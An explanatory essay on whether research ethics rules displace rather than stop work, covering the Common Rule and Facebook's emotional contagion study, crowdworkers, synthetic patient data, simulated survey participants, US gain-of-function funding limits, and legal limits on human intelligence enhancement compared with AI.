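The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A hospital that surveys patients to learn how waiting affects patients in general is doing research in this sense, but a hospital that runs the same survey only to improve its own waiting room probably is not. UT Tyler's *Key Definitions* explains that the rule excludes four kinds of activity, including journalism and public health surveillance.

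A human subject is a living individual about whom an investigator does either of two things:

- obtains information or biological specimens by intervening or interacting with the person, and then uses, studies or analyses them;
- obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates private information or specimens that identify the person.

In *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (2022), Kaushik, Lipton and London note that changing someone's surroundings can count as an intervention, and that any communication counts as interaction. Low-risk surveys can be exempt, but the ethics board must certify the exemption.

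According to Kaushik and colleagues, the rule covers research without federal funding or other federal involvement only if the institution has agreed to follow it. Research that a company funds itself is therefore normally exempt, although the FDA's separate rules cover drug trials.

| Activity at a university that follows the rule | Does it involve a human subject? |
|---|---|
| Interviewing patients about their illness | Yes, through interaction |
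| Reading medical records with names attached | Yes, through identifiable private information |
| Analysing de-identified records | No |
| Paying people to label text or photographs | Ethics boards disagree |
| Analysing synthetic patient records | Some universities say no |
| Putting survey questions to a language model | No, because the model is not a living individual |

Other countries have different rules on when research needs committee review. WHO's *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026) reports that Switzerland does not require it for research on anonymised data, while the Indian Council of Medical Research requires it for research using health data sets.

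### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some friends' posts from the News Feeds of 689,003 users. One group lost some posts containing positive words, another lost some containing negative words, and control groups lost posts at random. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand, and slightly more negative ones. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the result in June 2014 as evidence that emotions spread through social networks.

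The study caused an outcry. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, the two main objections were that users had consented to nothing beyond Facebook's standard terms and that no third party had meaningfully reviewed the study's ethics.

Kramer worked for Facebook, while Guillory and Hancock were at Cornell University at the time of the experiment. Cornell's ethics board decided that the project fell outside its programme because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma (2014), accepted that Facebook did not have to follow the Common Rule and that the rule did not stop the Cornell researchers from using the data. But Verma was concerned that Facebook might not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out.

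Susan Fiske, who edited the paper, told the journalist Adrienne LaFrance that the researchers had described their material as a "pre-existing dataset", in remarks that Retraction Watch quoted. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Kramer alone ran the experiment and analysed the data, but all three researchers designed the research. That is hard to reconcile with Fiske's account, because helping to design a manipulation is more than studying data a company already had.

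The Common Rule probably did not send this research to Facebook, because only Facebook could alter the News Feed. The paper describes the experiment as one of the tests the company continually runs on the feed. The gap in the rule did, however, let academics take part and publish without independent review. The average effect on users was tiny, but a few vulnerable people could still have been seriously harmed, and nobody outside the company had to check for this.

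The criticism itself may have led companies to publish fewer of their experiments. *Misjudgements will drive social trials underground*, a 2014 comment in Nature, predicted this in its title. A company that fears bad publicity can keep experimenting and stop publishing. Outsiders would then see fewer studies and might wrongly conclude that the company was running fewer experiments.

### Meyer's reply

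The bioethicist Michelle Meyer thinks people judge experiments by a stricter standard than the untested practices those experiments would replace. Meyer (2015) argues that running an experiment without consent is sometimes more ethical than imposing one option on everyone based on a hunch. In Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*, she points out that the launch of Facebook itself radically changed how people express themselves, with unknown effects on their mental health.

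Meyer and colleagues later found the same attitude in 16 tests, described in Marginal Revolution's *Why Do Experiments Make People Uneasy?* (2019). In one, 679 people rated ways for a hospital director to reduce infections. People tended to object to an experiment comparing two measures even when they would have accepted either measure for everyone.

Suppose a company must choose between two designs for a million users. One would harm 1 percent of them and the other 3 percent, but nobody knows which is which. If the company guesses, it harms 20,000 people on average. If it first tries each design on 10,000 people, it harms 400 people in the test, learns which design is safer, and then harms 9,800 of the remaining 980,000, for a total of 10,200, about half as many. If review is so slow that the company guesses instead, it displaces research into something more harmful, with q well above 1.

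However, the example assumes that the company measures harm and then picks the safer design. Facebook described its experiment as a test of whether emotional posts are more engaging, and a company could use the answer to choose the more harmful feed. Meyer's argument works better for a hospital trying to reduce infections, because the hospital measures what it wants to improve. The argument also supports quick review more than no review, since a director whose board approved the infection trial within a week would have little reason to skip review.

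### Are crowdworkers human subjects?

Machine-learning researchers often hire crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Kaushik and colleagues cite a count of 703 papers at the top language-processing conferences from 2015 to 2020 that used crowdworkers. Only 14 of them, about 2 percent, mentioned ethics review or an exemption from it.

The other 689 did not necessarily break the rule. A human subject is someone *about* whom researchers obtain information, but a worker who marks the verbs in a sentence supplies information about the sentence. Kaushik and colleagues think these workers are best understood as extra labour for the research team. Researchers often do the same labelling themselves, and nobody considers them subjects of their own study.

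Other studies are about the workers themselves. In one, researchers asked some workers to write questions about a passage, paid others a bonus for questions that fooled an AI model, and compared the two groups, so the workers were human subjects. University boards disagree about which studies count as human-subjects research. Whittier College's board says that interviews about things or policies may not count, while Loyola University's guidance covers any published research based on interviews or surveys, whatever their topic.

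Researchers can also escape review by splitting a study between two teams. One team collects text from crowdworkers, trains a model on it and releases the data with an anonymous code for each worker. Another team then uses the codes to study the workers. In a similar case, several groups released such data, and other researchers used it to train models that predict which worker wrote a document. Possibly nobody needed approval, because the collecting teams did not analyse the workers, and the analysing team never dealt with them or learned who they were. A single team doing both the collection and the analysis would have needed it.

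Kaushik and colleagues would add the "release" of data to the activities that make someone a human subject. One team could also split its work between two protocols, so they suggest that boards may need to consider related studies together. Lewis and Holm made a similar point about committees that assess embryo models one protocol at a time.

None of this shows that anyone split a study to avoid review. Researchers in this field often think of questions about the workers only after collecting the data. They came to rely on crowdworkers because they wanted much larger data sets and could easily hire temporary labour online, so cost and scale explain the shift better than the rule does.

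Splitting a study leaves most of the risk in place. Anonymous codes limit misuse of the data but don't reduce the risks of the task itself. One group of researchers, for example, asked workers to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. WHO reports that people who filter violent or disturbing material out of data sets, often for low pay and without counselling, can suffer psychological distress. Kaushik and colleagues would protect workers who aren't research subjects through employment and workplace-safety rules. That seems right, because an ethics board has no power over wages on a website.

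### Synthetic patient records

In September 2025 Nature published a report headlined "AI-generated medical data can sidestep usual ethics review, universities say". Washington University in St. Louis (WashU), whose medical school lists the report in its news coverage, gives researchers access to software called MDClone. A researcher chooses a group of patients and the details needed about each, and the software models the statistical patterns among similar patients and generates new records that share them. No synthetic record corresponds to a real person. According to WashU's *MDClone*, the data contain no protected health information, so using them is not human-subjects research and needs no ethics board approval.

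*Spot the difference* (Foraker, Yu and colleagues, 2020), whose research team included MDClone staff, compared the results of three analyses run on both real and synthetic records. In a study of injured children in intensive care, MDClone's software turned 410 real patients into 401 synthetic ones. The correlation between a child's predicted risk of death and the number of monitor alarms was 0.34 in both sets. But the longest stay was 73.3 days in the real data and 34.3 in the synthetic data, because the software leaves out outliers that might identify someone. This protects unusual patients but makes the data less useful for studying them.

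Because Foraker and colleagues found no statistically significant differences, they inferred that researchers would draw the same conclusions from the real and synthetic records. But that result doesn't show that any differences are too small to matter. More recently, *Can synthetic data reproduce real-world findings in epidemiology?* found that another method closely replicated results across diverse data sets. Baschet, Marque and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Challenges in Using Synthetic Data for Health Research*, still consider validity and generalisability insufficiently addressed in cardiology. A method that works for common conditions can also fail for rare ones.

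In *Protecting patient privacy in tabular synthetic health data*, Pilgram, Ko and colleagues (2025) answer the privacy objection that synthetic data provide a "widening legal loophole" by citing privacy regulators in the UK, Singapore and South Korea. All three count making synthetic data from real records as using personal information, and they treat the result as non-personal only under certain conditions. But a model that copies its source records too closely can still reveal information about a real patient, and the regulators have not settled how low that risk must be.

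Privacy law also leaves out some of what an ethics board would consider. *Synthetic data in medical imaging within the EHDS* notes that the original patients may not have agreed to this use of their records. WHO warns that research on anonymous data can still stigmatise a group or help insurers discriminate against it. Synthetic data preserve the group patterns that make this possible. Some ethics committees do review such work. Ghent University Hospital's committee approved a protocol for generating and using synthetic discharge letters, according to *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters*.

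Ethics review is more likely to have caused the shift to synthetic data than the move to companies or crowdworkers. A Washington University researcher presents the absence of the "regulatory hurdle" as an advantage in Healthcare Innovation's *Washington University Informatics Researchers Describe Value of Synthetic Data*. The university's Philip Payne says in InformationWeek's *How Synthetic Data Accelerates Coronavirus Research* that investigators can watch a training video, sign an agreement and start work. For a limited set of real records, they first need board approval. Getting the data then usually takes another one to three weeks and costs about $150, according to WashU's *Levels of MDClone Data Accessibility and Pricing*.

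But ethics review is only one obstacle to getting real data. Pilgram and colleagues cite five studies of attempts to get individual-level data from other authors, with success rates from 0 to 58 percent. Authors who held the data could refuse to share it whatever an ethics board decided. An American researcher who only wanted to avoid review could also have used de-identified real records, which the Common Rule already did not cover. Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) reports that Canadian researchers built synthetic populations for pandemic planning from open data, so they were probably not trying to avoid review of patient records.

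Synthetic data do not always replace reviewed research either. Washington University offers them partly so that researchers can test hypotheses and code before a study. Someone who finds a promising pattern may then apply for the real records, so synthetic data can lead to extra applications.

### Simulated participants

Researchers can also ask a language model to answer a survey as if it were, say, a retired farmer. The Common Rule does not protect simulated people, though it could apply if researchers built one from identifiable private information about a real person.

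In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) took a well-known survey experiment on how accurate people perceive information to be and turned each human observation into a prompt. They asked several models for an answer from 0 to 10 and ran the same statistical analysis on the human and simulated answers. The models reproduced the direction of several effects, but the size of the effects varied between models and did not consistently match the size in people. A researcher might use such a simulation to choose which ideas to test, but not to decide whether an effect is large enough to justify a policy.

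A model can also match a group's average answer while misjudging the people in it. If half of a group answers 2 and half answers 8, a model that always answers 5 matches the average but is off by 3 points for every person and hides the disagreement. *Beyond Averages* (2026) therefore tests models on the whole distribution of answers. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) reports that telling a model more about each person, through richer personas, does not make it accurate about individuals.

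Simulations of people, like embryo models, depend on the research they are supposed to replace, because building and checking them still requires people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a paper on validating simulations as evidence, cites a 2025 data set for making "digital twins" of over 2,000 people from their answers to more than 500 questions.

Cost and speed are more likely than ethics review to explain the interest in simulated participants. An anonymous survey of adults may qualify for an exemption, so skipping review saves little, while paying thousands of respondents is expensive. Review could matter more for studies of children or experiments meant to cause distress. Simulations of those studies would also be the hardest to check against real people.

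Simulation removes nearly all the risk to participants, so q is close to zero if only they count. But unreliable findings can harm people who depend on them, just as a non-animal safety test that misses a poison can harm consumers. If a simulation exaggerates how well a leaflet persuades patients to take their medicine, a health service may drop a more effective method.

### What ethics-board records could show

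The growth of these substitutes does not by itself show how much ethics review contributed to it. Universities hold much of the missing evidence: how many applications their review boards receive, how long approval takes, which studies the boards exempt or declare outside the rule, and when they began waiving review for a new kind of data.

Synthetic data would be the easiest case to test, because similar hospitals can use the same software under different policies. Suppose hospitals that waive review each produce 90 synthetic-data projects a year, while similar hospitals that require it produce 60. About 30 of the 90 would then be due to the waiver, and the other 60 would have happened anyway. If the hospitals with a waiver also each receive 20 fewer applications a year to study real records, about 20 of those 30 projects may have replaced reviewed studies, and the other 10 would be new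 work.

To test whether researchers split crowdworker studies to avoid review, analysts could compare universities whose boards define human subjects narrowly, as Whittier's does, with those whose boards define them broadly, as Loyola's does. Splitting a study avoids review only under the narrow definition, because under the broad one the team collecting the data needs review anyway. If researchers split studies for this reason, splitting should be more common at universities with narrow definitions.

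To test whether review or cost drives the shift to simulated participants, analysts could sort studies by the review they would have needed with real people. If review drives it, simulation should spread fastest in studies that would have gone to a full committee. If cost does, simulation should spread fastest in large, expensive surveys, including harmless ones that boards would have exempted.

University records are least useful for studying companies, which apply for ethics review only when they work with an institution that requires it. Researchers would need Facebook's own logs to find out whether it ran fewer experiments after 2014 or only published fewer. Ethics boards could at least record every request to use data from a company experiment, and whether the academics making the request helped design the experiment.

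## Do limits on public funding reduce dangerous pathogen research or relocate it?

American limits on dangerous pathogen research are tied to federal funding, just as the Common Rule's protections for human subjects are, so privately funded work can fall outside the limits. This gap matters more for pathogen research, because a virus that escapes from a privately funded laboratory is as dangerous as one that escapes from a publicly funded one.

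### From a pause to a ban

In 2011 two groups of scientists revealed that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes how flu researchers agreed to a 60-day halt in January 2012 and kept it in place for a year.

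In 2014 federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and one found forgotten vials of smallpox virus. None of these incidents involved making a pathogen more dangerous, but that October the White House paused federal funding for projects expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. A month later, *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* (Shea, 2014) reported that the main funding institute had written to at least 14 institutions about 18 grants or contracts. The institute had awarded 1,008 grants in the 2013 financial year, so the pause affected a narrow field. The NIH's director, Francis Collins, later said that 21 projects had been paused and 10 of them received exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*.

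In December 2017 HHS replaced its pause with case-by-case review. Reviewers looked at any proposal likely to produce a pathogen that could spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious disease, whatever organism the scientists started with, whereas the pause had applied to a list of viruses. Surveillance and vaccine production were exempt. HHS reviewed only four proposals in seven years. It approved two with changes, funded the less risky parts of a third and rejected the fourth.

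The Biden administration wrote a broader policy due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order against "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had briefly advised the NIH on the new rules, told Reason (2025) that nothing practical had stopped the White House from meeting its deadline. The replacement came out on 28 July 2026, almost eleven months late.

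### What the 2026 policy bans

Seven outcomes can bring work with a biological agent under the funding ban of the U.S. Government:

- making the agent more harmful;
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it;
- making it resistant to treatment or prevention, or harder to detect;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
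- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

The ban on making agents more harmful also covers creating mirror organisms. These hypothetical microbes would be made of mirror images of the molecules in natural life, and scientists have warned that immune systems might not recognise them.

If a project might produce one of these outcomes, an independent board must decide whether the ban covers it before an agency can fund it. The board should normally decide within 90 days, and it may audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work is not covered. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose their current federal funding and be barred from new life-science money for up to five years. The policy still allows most purely computational work, and a government group will monitor developments in AI and biology, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences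 policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports.

How the policy treats an experiment that meets the definition depends on who pays and where the work happens:

| Source of money | Place | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Federal | US | Banned |
| Other | US institution with federal life-science funding | Allowed, but the institution must report it every year |
| Other | US institution without federal funding | Allowed, though the government encourages equivalent oversight |
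| Federal | Country of concern, such as China | Banned, like all other life-science research there |
| Federal | Any other country | Banned, and other risky research needs a check on local oversight |
| Foreign | Abroad | Outside the policy |

A university scientist could therefore replace a federal grant with a charity's money, but the university would have to report this to the government. These reports could help officials measure how much research moves to private funders. Outsiders may learn little, because agencies will treat the reports as proprietary business information where appropriate.

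Some rules still apply to privately funded research. The Federal Select Agent Program controls work with listed pathogens and toxins regardless of who funds it, and the 2026 policy leaves the programme in place. An interagency working group will consider how to manage other privately funded research.

### Did the work stop or move?

No known study has measured how much research moved elsewhere after the 2014 pause. Shea listed movement to less restrictive countries as one possible effect, alongside delays and scientists leaving the field for lack of money. WNYC's *NIH Lifts Ban On Research That Could Make Deadly Viruses Even Worse* (2017) reports only that some scientists "wondered" whether overseas laboratories would take over the work.

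The restrictions paused the work of at least one prominent scientist, despite another common claim that they changed nothing. The virologist Ron Fouchier, who led one of the ferret studies, said the pause had put his NIH-funded research on hold for several years. His laboratory is in the Netherlands, so the best-documented effect abroad is that American policy stopped work there. Mind Matters' *U.S. Moratorium(ish) on Gain-of-Function Research* (2021) repeats a Vanity Fair quotation in which an unnamed NIH official said that everyone had "gone wink-wink" and continued, but this account is second-hand.

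HHS reviewed two of the frozen projects in 2018 and approved them with changes, so they were delayed. The other nine had neither an exemption nor a later review. Suppose three of the 11 projects without exemptions had reappeared under other funders. Then d would be 3/11, or about 0.27, and the pause would have backfired only if those three became more than 3.7 times as risky on average. With so few projects, one reckless laboratory could determine whether the pause backfired. Anyone with the NIH's records could trace what happened to each project, which would be more useful than estimating a trend.

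Publication counts are too coarse to show whether funding limits reduce dangerous pathogen research or relocate it. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, authors with US affiliations contributed to about half of the papers it found on gain- and loss-of-function research from 2000 to mid-2022. But more of those papers include loss-of-function studies, which weaken or remove a property, than gain-of-function studies, and most gain-of-function work is uncontroversial. Changes in the work of a few paused laboratories would barely affect the total.

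Outbreaks also make publication trends harder to interpret. *Scientometric trends for coronaviruses and other emerging viral infections* found that the rate of publication on a virus drops sharply once its epidemic ends, so the pause may not have caused a fall in papers on SARS or MERS after 2014. The effects of the 2025 suspensions will be even harder to isolate. The NIH terminated more than 2,500 grants between March and June that year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research*, and some scientists who left the US or changed fields will have done so because of those cuts.

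Evidence from other research suggests that much of the work would stop. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024) studied American laboratories that relied on a single major NIH grant. When funding was interrupted, staff became more likely to leave their universities early and to move abroad, though scientists who emigrate do not necessarily take their projects with them. About 96 percent of the graduate students and postdocs who became nonemployed after an interruption also became less likely to publish.

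Cutting links with China also seems to have reduced the quality of research on both sides. In *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues compared American life scientists who had collaborators in China with those who had collaborators in other foreign countries. Those with Chinese collaborators became less productive during US investigations of foreign influence, especially after adjusting for the quality of their papers. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2023) found that the US government's China Initiative lowered the average quality of publications by Chinese researchers who had previously worked with Americans. Both studies cover ordinary science, and a government might replace lost American money more readily for a pathogen project it considers strategically important than for a typical laboratory.

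Even a little displacement could be dangerous if the work moves to a less careful laboratory. The NIH's grant for coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology required scientists to stop and report if a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. (The NIH says the viruses in that project were too different from the COVID-19 virus to have produced it.) A laboratory that finds another funder no longer has to meet such conditions, so q can rise even if the experiment stays the same.

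Some dangerous work may also have continued on federal money without special review. Epstein cites a survey in which 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, the category that HHS was supposed to review. Several may have worked at the same institution, but their answers still suggest that dozens of institutions did such research, while only four projects were reviewed. Epstein thinks either the respondents misunderstood the category or the policy was missing most of the work. Some of the unreviewed work may also have been privately funded. The survey cannot separate these explanations, but it does give reason to doubt that a lack of applications proves the research had stopped.

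### Are there safer ways to answer the same questions?

In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani argued that safer approaches could answer most of the questions used to justify these experiments. Scientists could compare flu strains that already infect people with strains that do not, or study single viral proteins instead of whole viruses. Lipsitch and Galvani also estimated the risk of accidents. If each American high-containment laboratory has a 0.2 percent chance per year of an accidental infection, ten laboratories working for ten years have a chance of

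1 − 0.998^100 ≈ 18 percent

of at least one. Most such infections would go no further, but an infection with a highly transmissible new virus could start a pandemic.

Defenders reply that some questions can't be answered any other way. Suppose scientists find one worrying mutation in one sample of bird flu and a second mutation in another. To test directly whether the combination is viable and how easily it spreads, they need a virus with both. Samuel Stanley, who chaired the government's biosecurity advisory board, argued that nature will produce enhanced strains anyway and that research can help people recognise them in time. In a more ordinary example from Discover, no small animal could serve as a model for MERS as it exists in nature, so researchers had to adapt the virus to animals before they could use those animals to study the disease and develop drugs.

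Lipsitch has conceded that only dangerous experiments can answer some questions, such as whether a natural strain could evolve to become highly contagious, but he thinks this creates a loophole. Since 2013, US reviewers have asked whether a less risky method could answer the same question. The more narrowly a scientist frames the question, the less likely it is that a safer method could answer it. Only one experiment may be able to answer "Does this exact combination of mutations spread between mammals?", while many could help answer "How can we prepare for bird flu?" Anyone who wants to steer research towards safer methods, as supporters of differential technology development do, should therefore ask how much the answer would help.

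Earlier US rules contained a partial test of this kind. From 2017, a pathogen scientists proposed to create had to be "a credible source of a potential future human pandemic." Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle because it ruled out inventing a threat that would probably never arise otherwise. The 2024 policy dropped the requirement, a change Epstein finds hard to explain.

Some researchers have planned to use a safer method. When the pause ended, James Paulson of the Scripps Research Institute said his team would probably seek approval to study how certain mutations affect transmission, using weakened flu viruses instead of the deadly H7N9 strain. Using weakened viruses would greatly reduce q, although the results might not apply fully to the dangerous strain. The plan also shows that funding rules can permit a substitute without closing the whole field.

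### The cost of broad wording

The 2014 pause named three kinds of virus, so it did not cover an unlisted pathogen that became equally dangerous. The 2026 policy covers all biological agents, including those that harm only crops or animals. This closes gaps, but it also includes research that nobody expects to cause a pandemic.

The NIH suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of which involved tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a news report in Science. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so scientists do not usually consider it a likely source of a dangerous outbreak. Other suspended projects studied antibodies without directly using a pathogen. The suspensions will continue until agencies issue guidance and set up the new review system.

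Suppose a narrow rule stops eight projects, three of them dangerous, while a broad rule stops 40, four of them dangerous. The broad rule stops one more dangerous project and 31 more harmless ones. That could be worthwhile if the extra dangerous project might start a pandemic, but delaying harmless research can also cause deaths if it concerns a disease like tuberculosis, which kills more than a million people a year. Displacement is desirable for the harmless projects, because a charity that funds a halted tuberculosis study preserves its benefits at little risk.

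Microbiologists object to the 2026 policy mainly because it could stop useful work. The American Society for Microbiology says the banned categories are so broad that shutting them down "will impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats". Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, is quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* as saying that the US should invest in safer facilities and training instead. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall points out that researchers often run an experiment because they cannot predict its result. Epstein answers this older complaint by saying that a rule meant to prevent dangerous experiments has to rely on predictions, since waiting for the result would defeat its purpose.

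Some supporters of tighter control are also uneasy. Lipsitch thinks agencies could apply the 2026 policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that he gave the 2024 policy an A minus and called it much clearer than earlier guidance. Both policies use almost the same test of likelihood, which is whether experts would expect an outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". Much of the new uncertainty comes from the definition of harm. The 2024 policy's tightest controls focused on pathogens that could spread widely among people. The 2026 definition of serious harm to society includes dangerous information and trade losses in an important farm commodity.

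Vague wording and a possible five-year loss of funding can discourage scientists from work that the policy permits. Quick decisions from the review board and clear examples of research that needs no review would help. The NIH is trying to broaden its general biosafety rules while making them less burdensome. Its current guidelines apply to work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, so they can miss an unmodified pathogen that is just as dangerous. A draft described by NIH (2026) would also cover natural disease-causing agents and toxins, and NIH promises less red tape for low-risk research in its *Request for Comment* (2026).

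Broad wording also makes it harder to extend the ban to private funders, because a rule that binds everyone has to be more precise than a condition on government grants, which can be fairly vague. Lipsitch wanted the 2014 pause to cover privately funded experiments. Epstein suggests that officials might do this without a new act of Congress, by adding enhanced pathogens to the select-agent list and defining them by their properties instead of by name. But a court might strike down such a definition if scientists could not tell which experiments it prohibited.

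## Did limits on altering humans leave AI as the open route to greater intelligence?

Limits on pathogen research may move an experiment to another laboratory or funder, but microbiologists still do the work. A bolder claim is that rules can push effort from one science into another. On this view, governments restricted the biological ways of raising intelligence but left the engineering route open, so talent and money went into AI.

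*Should Pandora's Brain Be Regulated?* (Moreno, 2019) draws the contrast behind this claim. When the essay appeared in May 2019, a great deal of regulation covered experiments that might accidentally create a "smart" laboratory animal, such as putting human neurons into a primate embryo, but none covered engineering that might lead to superhuman AI.

Moreno did not argue that the first fact explains the second, and the essay gives a reason to doubt it. Moreno thinks a machine is vastly more likely than a laboratory animal to reach general intelligence, even without oversight of the animal research. Animal skulls are the wrong shape for a human brain. Changing certain genes has improved mice's performance in mazes, but only within the range of what mice can do.

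The gap between the rules for AI and the rules for altering humans has narrowed since 2019. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and in 2025 California passed a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither law requires a company to get permission before training a model, whereas an American company needs FDA permission before testing a risky brain implant in people.

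### Smarter people instead of smarter machines

Some people worried about AI want humanity to increase human intelligence biologically first. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares lead the thinking at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI. According to a discussion of the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, both believe people should enhance their own minds before attempting alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend.

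TsviBT (2026) argues in *New cause area* for reprogenetics, which is biotechnology that lets parents make choices about a future child's genome. The argument is that humanity is short of good ideas and would have more if it had more exceptionally clever people. *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* adds that slightly modified humans would probably keep human values. It also argues that they would grow up in many different families, so no single company would control them, and that change would be slow enough for governments to keep up.

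Beren (2025), in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment*, doubts that enhanced humans would be safer than AI. People have selfish drives, and some are good at hiding them. Engineers can pause an AI model, copy it, restore an earlier version and monitor much of its reasoning, none of which they can do with a human brain.

Commenters on *New cause area* raised other objections. One called the proposal a form of eugenics that would drive people away from the charitable movement it addressed. Another feared that a country that adopted the technology would treat a neighbour that banned it as inferior. A third claimed that a charity working against lead poisoning can raise IQ for less than a dollar a point. No law prohibits that method, so legal barriers can't be the only reason people who want a more intelligent population have neglected biology.

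Another worry is that cleverer people would build dangerous AI sooner. If so, the biological route would speed up the engineering route instead of replacing it. TsviBT (2025) tries to answer this worry in *HIA and X-risk part 1*.

### What the rules restrict

Since 2015, Congress has stopped the FDA from considering pregnancies with edited embryos through a budget rider, a condition attached to spending bills that Congress has to keep renewing. Most countries with a policy on such pregnancies prohibit them. Limits on human cells in animals are narrower. The NIH won't fund experiments that put human pluripotent stem cells into very early primate embryos, but American researchers have transplanted human brain organoids into mice.

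| Route to greater intelligence | Main US restriction | State of the science |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing embryos by genetic score | Few limits | On sale, with small expected gains |
| Editing embryos for pregnancy | The FDA may not consider applications | Changing many genes reliably is still hard |
| Repeated selection using laboratory-made eggs and sperm | Clinical use would need approval | Scientists have made such cells in mice but not in humans |
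| Brain implants | Risky trials need FDA permission | No known way to raise intelligence much |
| Human cells in animals | The NIH will not fund some experiments | No animal has come close to human intelligence |

The strictest of these rules apply to the last step, when a clinic would start a pregnancy. Most of the earlier work is ordinary biology, such as growing stem cells and linking genes to traits, and scientists can do much of it in animals. TsviBT points out in an *FAQ* on reprogenetics that the technology for reducing a child's risk of disease is almost identical to that for raising intelligence, apart from the choice of genes.

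A rule aimed only at enhancement would be hard to write. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) argues that there are no enhancement technologies as such, because the same operation can treat one person's injury and give another an advantage. Developers can nearly always justify their research by pointing to a medical use. So the law has delayed the use of some biological methods but has not stopped the research that would make them possible.

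### How much could biology have delivered, and when?

Embryo selection is the method closest to use. A clinic creates several embryos by IVF, reads their DNA and gives each a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic differences on a trait. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score. The expected gain over an average embryo from the same parents, in IQ points, is roughly

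gain = 15 × √(R²/2) × i.

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. R² is the share of the variation between people that the polygenic score explains. The formula halves it because embryos with the same parents differ less than unrelated people do. The last term, i, is how far the highest-scoring embryo in a group typically is above the group's average. It is 1.16 standard deviations for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100.

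Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014) that choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 11.5 IQ points, and the best of 100 about 18.8. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Ehud Karavani and colleagues put the gain at only about 2.5 points with the polygenic scores then available.

The two estimates are compatible. The formula gives a gain of 11.5 points for ten embryos if the score explains half of the variation in IQ, which would take a nearly perfect score. It gives 2.8 points for five embryos if the score explains 5 percent. Testing more embryos helps surprisingly little. Going from ten to 100 increases the gain by less than two-thirds, and few couples could produce 100.

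Larger gains would need repeated selection. Scientists would turn the best embryo's cells into eggs and sperm, combine them with others to make new embryos, and select again without waiting for the embryos to grow into adults. Shulman and Bostrom thought five such rounds might raise IQ by up to 65 points. Beren expects clinics to need 15 to 30 years before they could use these methods widely, and the children would then need about 20 years to become useful researchers.

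Regulation accounts for only part of that wait. If rules account for half of the 15 to 30 years, the first large group of enhanced researchers would still be about 28 to 35 years away without them. Even if American clinics had begun selecting the best of ten embryos in 2014, with perfectly accurate genetic scores and no legal obstacles, the oldest of those children would now be about 11.

TsviBT accepts that reprogenetics would be "almost totally useless" if superhuman AI arrives within 15 years, but thinks people are too confident that it will. One of TsviBT's examples supposes a 5 percent chance each year that such AI arrives. Making strong human enhancement available in 40 years instead of 50 then matters if the AI arrives in the years between, which has a probability of

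0.95^40 − 0.95^50 ≈ 5 percent.

TsviBT counts this as a 5-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe, assuming that AI would otherwise cause a catastrophe and that enhanced people would prevent it. The benefit depends heavily on the yearly chance, falling to about 1 percent at 10 percent a year and about 0.01 percent at 20 percent a year.

### Did people and money move?

Even a distant prospect can attract investment, so the slowness of biology doesn't show whether rules moved effort into AI. The timing is better evidence, because AI was already growing quickly before Congress passed its rider on edited embryos at the end of 2015. In 2012 a neural network trained on two graphics chips and more than a million labelled photographs won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and in January 2014 Google bought the AI company DeepMind. Cheap computing and the huge collections of text and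 images on the internet helped AI grow.

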